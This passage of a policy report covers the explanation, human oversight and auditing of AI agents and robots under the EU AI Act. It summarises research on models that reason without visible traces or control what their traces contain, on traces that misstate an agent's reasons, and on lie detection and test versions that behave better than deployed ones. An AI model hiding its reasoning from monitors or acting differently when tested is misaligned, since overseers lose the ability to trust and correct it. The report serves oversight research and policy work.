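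Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on two abilities that could make traces less useful: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better base models and some architectural changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

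This may already be happening. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Cheng adds that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. A vendor that tested its agent's traces last year therefore cannot assume they are still as reliable if the model has changed.

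A trace is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide where to look. Its statements about events are the easiest to check. For the wrongly rejected candidate, the system might have written in its trace that the register showed no valid licence, while the log shows that the register returned an error. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend making such discrepancies explicit by linking each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed.

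Statements about motives are harder to check, but an investigator can rerun the step with one thing changed. To test the reason given for the graduation filter, she could remove the words "up-to-date skills" from the recruiter's request and repeat the step 50 times. If the agent still usually filters by graduation year, the trace gave the wrong reason. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends that when researchers use traces as evidence, they test whether those traces are representative and report the results. This would also be a sensible rule for companies that offer traces to a court.

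### Explaining a robot's movement

Engineers can record the reasons for a robot's action more reliably if they divide its software into steps. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes four steps. The first identifies objects and links each identification to the sensor readings that support it. The second estimates the situation, for example that a person is blocking the aisle. The third chooses an action and records the alternatives, and the fourth compares the intended movement with the actual one.

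In one of Temel's examples, the robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The record gives the distance and a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. It also includes two counterfactuals: the robot would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator can trace the decision back from the stop command to the risk estimate, then to the distance, and then to the laser scan.

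This is a better explanation than a list of important pixels because the investigator can test it by placing a dummy 2.1 metres from the robot and seeing whether the robot slows down. The explanation also resembles the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested in the credit case, although the injured worker has no equivalent right to it.

The evidence that the method works is limited. Temel tested it in a simulated 50-by-30-metre warehouse, with 100 decisions in each of five situations, such as a person crossing or a forklift approaching. At ten decisions a second, the test covers 50 seconds of operation. The simulation included missing sensor data and damaged records. The method traced 98.6% of decision factors back to sensor evidence and kept the action, alternatives and reasons for 98.1% of decisions.

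Those results largely reflect the fault rates that Temel chose. The paper's figures also do not quite agree, because Temel counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would leave 95.4% complete. Temel estimated the scores of SHAP and LIME without running them. Nobody asked accident investigators to use the records, and Temel acknowledges that real hardware could cause problems the simulation left out.

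The method's main limitation is that it needs software with separate steps whose results it can record. Many newer robots use a learned end-to-end controller, a single model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Such a model may never calculate a distance or a collision risk in a form anyone can read, and it may contain no rule about 2 metres. Engineers could add a separate module that estimates the distance and writes a reason, but the record would then describe the module and might not explain why the controller moved the arm.

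Some developers instead train the controller to write its reasoning before it moves. This reasoning raises the same doubts as an agent's reasoning trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines those doubts in driving models. A person compared 200 pairs of responses from one model before and after additional training. The planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the reasoning may not have produced the path.

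The researchers then used AI to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. They checked whether each model's reasoning and planned path responded appropriately, and whether the two matched. Every model did poorly. Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model, responded appropriately in its reasoning in 16.9% of scenes and in its planned path in 15.4%, but the two matched in only 4.6%. In one scene, it reasoned that it should yield to the cyclist but planned a path that steered without braking.

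A model that the researchers had trained to be consistent gave matching responses in 7.6% of scenes. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but in this sample it means about five scenes instead of three. The images were also artificial and another AI model judged the responses, so the percentages are weak evidence of how safely any of these models would drive.

Even if the reasoning always matched the car's movement, that would not prove the reasoning caused it. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could calculate its path separately and produce a matching explanation. A stricter test would overwrite part of the reasoning, such as by changing "keep lane" to "turn right". If the car still keeps its lane, the reasoning was not controlling it. The researchers consider this test impractical for training, but a manufacturer could run it on a sample of scenes before sale.

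The warehouse robot's manufacturer already has legal and engineering reasons to add a simple, separate safety scanner, and the scanner would also help it explain the robot's behavior. If the scanner is set to stop the arm when something comes within a fixed distance, the manufacturer can explain why the arm stopped or failed to stop, even if it can never explain why the arm took a particular path to a box.

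### Testing and explaining

Given these difficulties, some engineers would rather spend the effort on testing. A worker in the aisle mainly needs the robot to stop in time, and a manufacturer can measure that over thousands of trials. Patients accept many medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. A plausible but wrong explanation can do harm. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent's confident account may encourage people to trust it too readily.

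Past performance is also legitimate evidence for software. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, accept that reliability engineers have always used it, but argue that it is a mistake to treat an agent's good record as a sign of character. We can expect someone of good character to behave well in an unfamiliar situation, whereas an agent's record shows only how it behaved in the conditions it has met so far. Their argument is conceptual, but the driving results are at least consistent with it, since those models did badly once the researchers added hazards unlike their training data.

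People who must contest a decision have a different objection, which is that test results describe averages and they need to know about one case. Pathak's fraud-detection model was 98.46% accurate, which still means about 770 wrong decisions a day. A customer affected by one of these errors can't show that the model was wrong about them by knowing that it is usually right. If they know the reason for the decision, they can point out that the address was out of date or that the payment was to a relative.

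Knowing why a system acted can also reveal that it used an unlawful criterion, which accuracy tests may miss. The recruitment agent could find ten excellent warehouse managers in every search and still discriminate against older people each time. A test for age bias would probably detect this, but someone has to think of running it, and it would not show whether age counted against a particular candidate.

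The case for testing is therefore stronger in physical safety, where the movement itself causes the harm and a later explanation cannot undo it. For decisions about people's jobs, credit or benefits, testing cannot replace an explanation, because people can make little use of their right to challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The law broadly follows this division, but it is weakest for people whom an agent filters out early on, who may need an explanation most and whose right to one is least certain. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by stating in its final guidelines that leaving someone out of a search can be a decision under Article 86.

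## Keeping a person able to watch, correct and stop the system

If a recruitment agent filtered out candidates by graduation year, an explanation would help them afterwards, but a recruiter who saw the filter at the time could remove it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to make this possible. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. An agent that works alone for an hour therefore needs more oversight than a model that scores one CV at a time.

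Like the other high-risk requirements, Article 14 applies to the recruitment agent from December 2027. Its application to the warehouse robot depends on the Commission's machinery rules.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. For a CV-scoring model, good documentation and some sample scores may be enough. A recruiter overseeing the agent also needs to know which tools it has and what it is doing with them, so the vendor might provide a screen showing that a search found 2,000 people and how many each filter removed. The warehouse robot's supervisor needs to know when its cameras are likely to miss someone, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet.

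Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. This is a modest demand, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth rejection without reading it. The bias takes a different form with robots, where it can affect people who have no oversight role. A worker who has seen a robot stop a hundred times may step in front of it without looking.

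Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its guide to Article 14 that the provider build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it to train staff and see whether they notice the errors. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot and correct it. AESIA limits this mode to test environments, since a deliberate error in real use could cause harm.

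The third requirement is that overseers can interpret the output correctly. An agent's output includes every action it takes, and few recruiters can read a raw list of tool calls. A robot's output is movement, which people can see but may not be able to predict, so a light or a path projected on the floor can be more informative to them than a screen in the supervisor's office.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. Because nobody can unsend an agent's messages, the vendor has to build in time to intervene. If the agent holds rejections for 24 hours before sending them, the recruiter can cancel mistakes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that human approval does not make an action reversible. A payment that a manager approved is as hard to recover as one made without approval.

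Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, where it does no further harm. This is the hardest of the five to achieve for systems that act.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the whole list depends on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. It requires that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They add that system providers will often lack the information about the underlying model that good oversight requires, and that close supervision can remove an agent's main benefit, its ability to work by itself.

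The objection is strongest for large groups of agents that act faster than anyone can read. It is weaker for the recruitment agent, because hiring takes weeks and the vendor can make the agent wait at important steps without much loss. A robot about to hit someone cannot wait for a person's decision, so its designers have to rely on other safeguards.

### How much the deployer has to do

A provider can design good oversight measures that deployers never use. Article 14 allows the provider to build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not oblige deployers to carry out the measures specified for them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They read the monitoring duty in Article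 26 as requiring deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend it when a risk appears. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

AESIA takes the opposite view, that the deployer must implement the provider's measures. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also read the Act as making the provider responsible for design and the deployer responsible for organising oversight in practice. Sirkkavaara's post *Article 14 at runtime* goes further and treats Article 14 itself as a duty on deployers to show effective oversight of each action, although the design requirements in Article 14 apply to providers.

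The wording of the AI Act suggests that deployers must carry out the human oversight measures in the provider's instructions. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, which must describe the human oversight measures under Article 13. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom would make little sense if deployers could ignore the measures. If the instructions for a hiring system require a recruiter to approve every rejection, an employer that switches off the approvals would therefore probably break the Act.

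Gardhouse and colleagues are still right to worry about the result, because the deployer's duty is only as specific as the instructions. A vendor that wants to sell to busy employers may write only "ensure appropriate human oversight". The employer could then appoint a competent recruiter, give her 20 minutes a day and claim to have complied. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers, which should include enough time, but it doesn't specify how much. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on both the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. They could resolve this by specifying how detailed the instructions must be.

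None of this helps the workers around the warehouse robot, whose safety AI falls outside Article 26.

### Four forms of oversight

People can approve actions beforehand, watch the system live, set limits before it starts or review what it did.

| Form of oversight | Recruitment agent | Warehouse robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A recruiter approves each rejection before the agent sends it | A supervisor approves a new task or route, but not each movement | Reviewers get tired and approve out of habit |
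| Live monitoring with power to stop | A recruiter follows the agent's steps and can pause it | A supervisor watches several robots and can stop any of them | People lose concentration and react late |
| Limits set in advance | The agent cannot filter by age or graduation year | The robot slows down near people and stays in marked aisles | Nobody can foresee every situation |
| Later review | The employer looks for patterns in a month of searches | Engineers study near misses | The harm may already have happened |

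AESIA distinguishes a human in the loop, who intervenes in every action, from a human on the loop, who supervises afterwards and can reverse what the system did. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends having a person validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend supervision afterwards, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to undo. The system should also record what it proposed and what the person finally did.

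This advice suits AESIA's two examples, an insulin pump that proposes doses and a system that proposes how much aid to give a family, because a doctor or official can examine each proposal separately. Applied literally to the recruitment agent, it would require a recruiter to approve every search and every profile the agent opened. A more workable version would have the recruiter approve every decision that affects a person's chances, including the choice of search filters. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the July 2026 amendments.

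Singapore's IMDA asks for approval only at significant checkpoints. It recommends them for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
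- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

IMDA says a request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. Sometimes it is better to let the reviewer edit a plan than just accept or reject it, and for high-risk actions an organisation can require a written reason. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complicated commands in plain language. Before copying a database, for example, it tells the user that the original will stay unchanged. It can also ask again about a previously approved command if a new version looks suspicious.

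In another case study, similar to the recruitment agent, the recruitment software company X0PA keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It also trains users to recognise cases its agents may misjudge, such as unusual career paths. The checkpoints are sensibly placed, but the recruiter would also need to see the search filters, which are applied before the shortlist is made.

Checkpoints happen at fixed steps, whatever the agent has found. Safin and Balta contrast them with escalation, where the agent itself decides to ask for help, for example because its information is contradictory. Escalation saves time on routine cases, but an agent can only escalate what it recognises as doubtful. When the recruitment agent mistook a failed register search for proof that a candidate had no licence, it saw no reason to escalate. A fixed checkpoint before every rejection would have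 given the recruiter a chance to notice the mistake.

Software outside the agent can also decide what to escalate, by estimating the risk of each action. Sirkkavaara argues that the software should also report how uncertain each estimate is. An employer might let through an action with a risk score of 0.4 if the true value probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45, but want a person to review it if the value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85.

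### Setting the limits before the agent starts

Software can enforce some limits without a human reviewer. IMDA recommends blocking forbidden actions in the software around the agent instead of only instructing the agent not to take them, especially when the risk is high. If the search tool has no graduation-year filter, the agent cannot apply one, however it interprets "up-to-date skills". If an action needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the agent should also have to refuse the action by default.

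Baum and colleagues develop this into a broader approach they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" covering the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions for handing a decision back. The agent works within this agenda, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

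Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader might well have approved each refusal but would object to the pattern. Approval and live monitoring focus on individual actions, so they can easily miss this kind of harm. If the agenda says that supervising students has priority, the agent can follow that instruction and the leader can check the week's refusals against it.

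Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14(4). In their account, being able to inspect the agent's actions supports understanding, an agenda written as reasons supports interpretation, and being able to change that agenda supports overriding and stopping. They do not identify any part of the approach that addresses automation bias. This gap matters because someone who reviews the agent's records weekly can become as careless as someone who approves its actions hourly.

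The approach has other limits, several of which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. An agenda and a schedule of inspections can create an illusion of control if nobody does the inspections properly. Their analysis of responsibility covers one human supervisor and would need further work before it applied to institutions, which most employers are. It is also unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as substantially modifying the system, which would make the deployer its provider. The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiment, but Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and current technology cannot support it.

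Advance limits are still the most promising of the four forms for agents, mainly because they do not depend on someone paying attention at the right moment. They work best for things a person can define precisely, such as a spending limit or a filter the agent may not use, so the recruiter still has to judge a candidate with an unusual career.

### How well people supervise automated systems

The evidence on human supervision is discouraging. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

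Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts, though less often than they mislead less experienced people. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 on 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group scored 82% and 46%. Even the most experienced radiologists would have been a weak safeguard against a faulty system, although they were looking at one image at a time and knew that their job was to check it.

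Rare problems are especially easy to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for target objects in images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of a fairly reliable agent also has to spot rare problems, because nearly everything they check is fine.

A person monitoring a system live also needs time to take control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested how quickly drivers in a simulator took back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. An average would hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety.

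Little comparable research exists on agents, but Anthropic's 2026 research on agent autonomy compared new and experienced users of its coding product. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This may be a sensible adjustment, but the figures do not measure whether users interrupted at the right times.

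The laboratory studies have limits too. Students in a simulator have less at stake than a pilot, and a recruiter has more time to decide than a driver. But the results are broadly consistent across quite different tasks. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them.

IMDA suggests monitoring reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it can also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A very short response time can be a sign of fatigue.

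### Illustration: reviewing an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day

Suppose an employer's agents take 2,000 actions a day, and 20 of them are harmful. Software escalates 100 of the actions to a reviewer, including 16 of the harmful ones. The reviewer stops 70% of the harmful actions she sees.

| Step | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Total per day | 20 |
| Never escalated | 4 |
| Escalated to the reviewer | 16 |
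| Stopped by the reviewer (70% of 16) | about 11 |
| Missed by the reviewer | about 5 |
| Getting through in total (4 + 5) | about 9 |

At 3 minutes each, the 100 reviews take one person 5 hours a day. The employer prevents slightly more than half of the harm this way.

Even a perfect reviewer would let through the four harmful actions that she never sees, and the current reviewer would let through six even with a perfect filter. Reviewing all 2,000 actions would take 100 hours a day, or more than 12 full-time reviewers, and only 1% of the actions would be harmful. Wolfe's experiment suggests that these reviewers would miss a larger share of the harmful actions than a reviewer whose queue is 16% harmful.

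Escalating more actions can even make matters worse. Suppose the software now escalates 200 actions, including 18 of the harmful ones. If the reviewer still stopped 70% of those 18, about seven harmful actions would get through instead of nine. But she now has 10 hours of work, twice as much as before. If she hurries and stops only 60%, about nine get through again.

The numbers are invented, and a real employer would need its own estimates. The calculation also gives all harmful actions equal weight, although one unlawful payment may matter more than ten clumsy emails. It shows why limits set in advance are valuable. If removing one dangerous permission prevents ten of the 20 harmful actions, nobody has to review those ten.

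### Illustration: stopping a robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second

For a robot, the reviewer's problem becomes one of distance. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and slows down by 1.5 m/s every second when it brakes. The distance it covers before stopping is:

*speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and slowing at 1.5 m/s² travels 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking. If a supervisor takes 1 second to react and press the button, the robot travels 1.5 m before it starts to brake, for a total of 2.25 m. If an automatic system reacts in 0.1 second, the robot travels 0.15 m before it starts to brake, for a total of 0.9 m.

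| Who or what stops the robot | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop (0.1 second) | 0.15 m | 0.75 m | 0.9 m |
| Supervisor nearby (1 second) | 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 2.25 m |
| Remote supervisor with a half-second video delay (1.5 seconds) | 2.25 m | 0.75 m | 3 m |

A worker stepping out 1.5 metres ahead would be safe with the automatic stop but not with either supervisor. Someone watching several robots would also probably need more than one second. If the worker is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, even the automatic stop needs a gap of about 2.7 metres, because the worker keeps moving until the robot has stopped.

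At half the speed, the supervisor who takes 1 second to react stops the robot within 0.94 m, almost as short a distance as the automatic stop achieves at full speed. Setting a speed limit near people is therefore a form of human oversight exercised in advance.

A stop button alone cannot meet the purpose of Article 14 for a robot that works close to people. EU machinery law already treats emergency stop devices as a back-up to other protective measures, not a substitute for them. The supervisor is more useful for handling problems that develop slowly, such as a robot that keeps returning to a blocked aisle, and for deciding when the robot can safely restart.

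### When stopping does not make the system safe

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, it loses power only after coming to a controlled halt. In a category 2 stop, it comes to a halt and keeps its power. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

The safest way to stop a machine depends on what it is doing. Cutting power to an arm that is holding a heavy crate may drop the crate, unless the gripper stays closed without power. A humanoid that loses power may fall over, and a drone will fall out of the air. If a surgical robot freezes with an instrument inside a patient, the patient is not safe until a surgeon can remove it. Stopping an insulin pump leaves the patient without insulin. AESIA therefore wants every system to have both a mechanism for immediate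 deactivation and a continuity plan so that the process it supports can recover.

Vehicles show how hard it is to define a safe state in advance. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, but it did not recognise that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in traffic, but here it would have been safer to stay still.

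Gardhouse and colleagues identify two difficulties with controlling software agents. An automatic kill switch needs triggers specified in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that matches none of them. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to restore, and an agent may already have done something irreversible. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss only software, but the Cruise taxi shows that the first difficulty also affects physical machines.

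Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. Suppose the recruitment agent is telling ten candidates that their interview has moved to Tuesday, and the recruiter stops it after the first message. The other nine will come on the wrong day. Any agents it has given tasks to may carry on, and queued emails may still go out. A good stop function would therefore end the program, withdraw the agent's permissions, halt the agents working for it, hold any queued messages and give the recruiter a list of unfinished tasks.

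The rules for model developers add little here. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that it discusses no specific model-level measures, such as emergency stops. The system provider therefore has to work out what a safe state would be. One practical approach is to go through the agent's tasks and ask what would happen if the agent stopped after each step. Where stopping would have bad results, the provider can rearrange the steps or make the agent complete a short group of them together.

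### Supervising vehicles from a distance

Vehicle law has the most detailed rules on remote supervision, and it distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle from elsewhere. A remote assistant responds to queries from the vehicle or approves a manoeuvre, while it continues to drive itself.

EU rules on fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, allow a remote intervention operator but do not let that person drive. German law requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who need not watch constantly but must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere suitable. Since December 2025, separate German rules have allowed remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period.

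California requires driverless cars to have a communication link with a remote operator, who can also use it to talk to passengers. Since July 2026, emergency services must also be able to reach a remote operator through the car. Britain's licensing system for operators is not yet running.

The 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry allow fully automated taxis to operate with remote safety staff, but each person may look after no more than three vehicles. This limit is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the vehicles need help. One person might comfortably assist 20 cars on quiet roads but struggle with two at a complicated junction.

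Many vehicles can also need remote help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights failed, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the replies were late. A regulator assessing remote supervision should therefore check how well it works in the worst hour as well as the average one, and what each vehicle does while it waits.

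Timing also matters in cars with a driver on board. Under the UN rules for automated lane-keeping, the car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it begins to stop on its own. Some of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that, so the car needs to be able to stop safely by itself.

The Machinery Regulation requires a remote supervisory function for some driverless machines. The supervisor may use it only to stop or restart the machine, or to move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area directly or through cameras. This rule sensibly prevents a person in an office from taking over a warehouse robot's ordinary work using delayed video.

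### Autonomous weapons

Military systems are outside the AI Act, and no treaty specifically requires human control of autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department considerable discretion. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts at the UN agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on a report covering three years of work, which had produced a set of elements for a possible instrument. Seven countries then proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)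 reports that the attempt failed on 21 November, when a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries in the forum decide by consensus, so any one of them can block negotiations in 2028.

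## Auditing a system that acts in the world

An audit tests whether safeguards such as a stop function work. The auditor compares the system with stated requirements, using evidence that another competent person could check. In EU product law, the main audit is the conformity assessment before sale. To audit a CV-scoring model, an auditor may only need to run a few thousand CVs through it and study the scores. But an auditor of the recruitment agent or the warehouse robot has to follow long sequences of actions in surroundings that nobody fully controls and that may have changed a month later.

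The auditor first defines the system's boundary and restates the legal duties as claims that a test could disprove. The auditor then obtains access, runs tests and examines the system in live operation, and finally decides which later changes would require a new audit.

### Who has to do it

For most Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, the provider audits its own product under the AI Act's internal control procedure. It verifies its quality management, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No one else has to review the evidence unless an authority requests it.

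| Auditor | When EU law involves it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Most Annex III systems and many machines | Its own product, but often little of the underlying model |
| Notified body | Biometric systems, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards; products such as the surgical robot; some safety functions of machines | Documentation and data; the model's parameters as a last resort |
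| National authority or AI Office | When it decides to investigate; neither audits every product | Documentation and data; source code as a last resort |
| Outside evaluator | By agreement with the company | Whatever the agreement allows |

The AI Act requires a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

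Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body argue that the AI Act relies so heavily on procedures from older product laws that its risk classification neglects risks specific to AI. They also question whether some of those procedures suit AI systems. The warehouse robot example supports their first point, since the need for an outside assessor can depend on whether the manufacturer bought or built the AI that detects people.

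Since 2023, New York City has allowed employers to screen applicants with some automated tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but need not compare them by age, and the rule protects only people who have applied. It would not cover the recruitment agent's graduation-year filter, which is a proxy for age and is applied to people the agent finds in a search.

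### Fixing the boundary

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the crashes largely to failures of integration. Without adequate review, Boeing had changed how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft, and the pilots had not learned to counter the software's errors. A test of the software alone could have missed both problems. Aviation authorities therefore expect requirements to be tested at the level where they apply, so a requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft.

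AI auditors rarely work this way. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that treated integration as central. Of these, 38 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and only four dealt with robots. The documents most often assessed technical performance, and only four assessed whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions. Some auditors claimed to have examined a system but had measured only the accuracy of its model. The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it misses later work on agents. It also excluded the ISO and IEEE standards that machine builders use, so it is better evidence about research than about industrial practice.

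Davis and colleagues distinguish three places where integration can fail, and these make a useful checklist for drawing a boundary. The first is between a system's own components, where the recruitment agent failed when it mistook the licence register's error for a missing licence. The second is between the system and its surroundings, including the recruiter who reads ten names without seeing the search filters. The third is between AI systems, such as the recruitment agent and a candidate's personal agent that answers its messages.

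An auditor should therefore record the agent's model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and connected systems. For the warehouse robot, the list also includes the gripper, the floor, the lighting and the separate safety scanner. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat hardware auditing as having no counterpart in the governance of purely digital AI. They also warn that an error in an early stage, such as perception, can spread to later ones. An auditor who examines the camera and the arm separately may miss this.

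### Turning duties into claims that a test could disprove

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but lets providers choose the numbers. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) shows how much judgment this involves. It turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that software can check in generative AI systems, and states every threshold. On two systems, these checks reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The paper acknowledges that its eight fairness measures will miss any bias they do not measure, and that others could reasonably read the Act differently.

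Automated checks like these are useful for documents and text outputs, but claims about a system that acts in the world have to describe what happens outside the software. The table gives possible examples.

| Requirement | CV-scoring model | Recruitment agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule any score | After a stop command, no queued message leaves and every connected agent halts | The arm halts without dropping its crate |
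| Logging | The log identifies the CV, the score and the model version | An outsider can reconstruct each search, filter and rejection from the log | The records of the camera, arm and base agree on the order of events |
| Robustness | Changing a CV's layout does not change its score | The agent never treats a failed search as a "no" | The robot misses a crouching worker less than once in 1,000 trials |

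No number of tests can prove that a system will never cause a particular harm, so an auditor should replace "never" with a maximum rate. Choosing that rate is partly a moral judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and under internal control the provider makes that judgment about its own product.

### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually want to see inside a model, while developers worry about trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access helps an auditor compared with other resources they could ask for. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, using size as the measure of computing power.

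In the first task, the probes estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, using 1,650 small models trained on artificial data. More queries and larger probes helped more than access did. The second task simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive here, and seeing the model's early layers helped most. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The main improvement came from the first hidden layer opened to the probes, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies absent from the probes' training, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did.

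The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Suppose the recruitment agent contacts 20% of suitable younger candidates but only 15% of equally suitable older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 900 profiles in each group. Permission to run 1,800 profiles would help more here than access to the model's hidden layers. If the auditor suspects that the version the vendor provides for testing behaves better than the one it sells, more queries to the test version will not help much.

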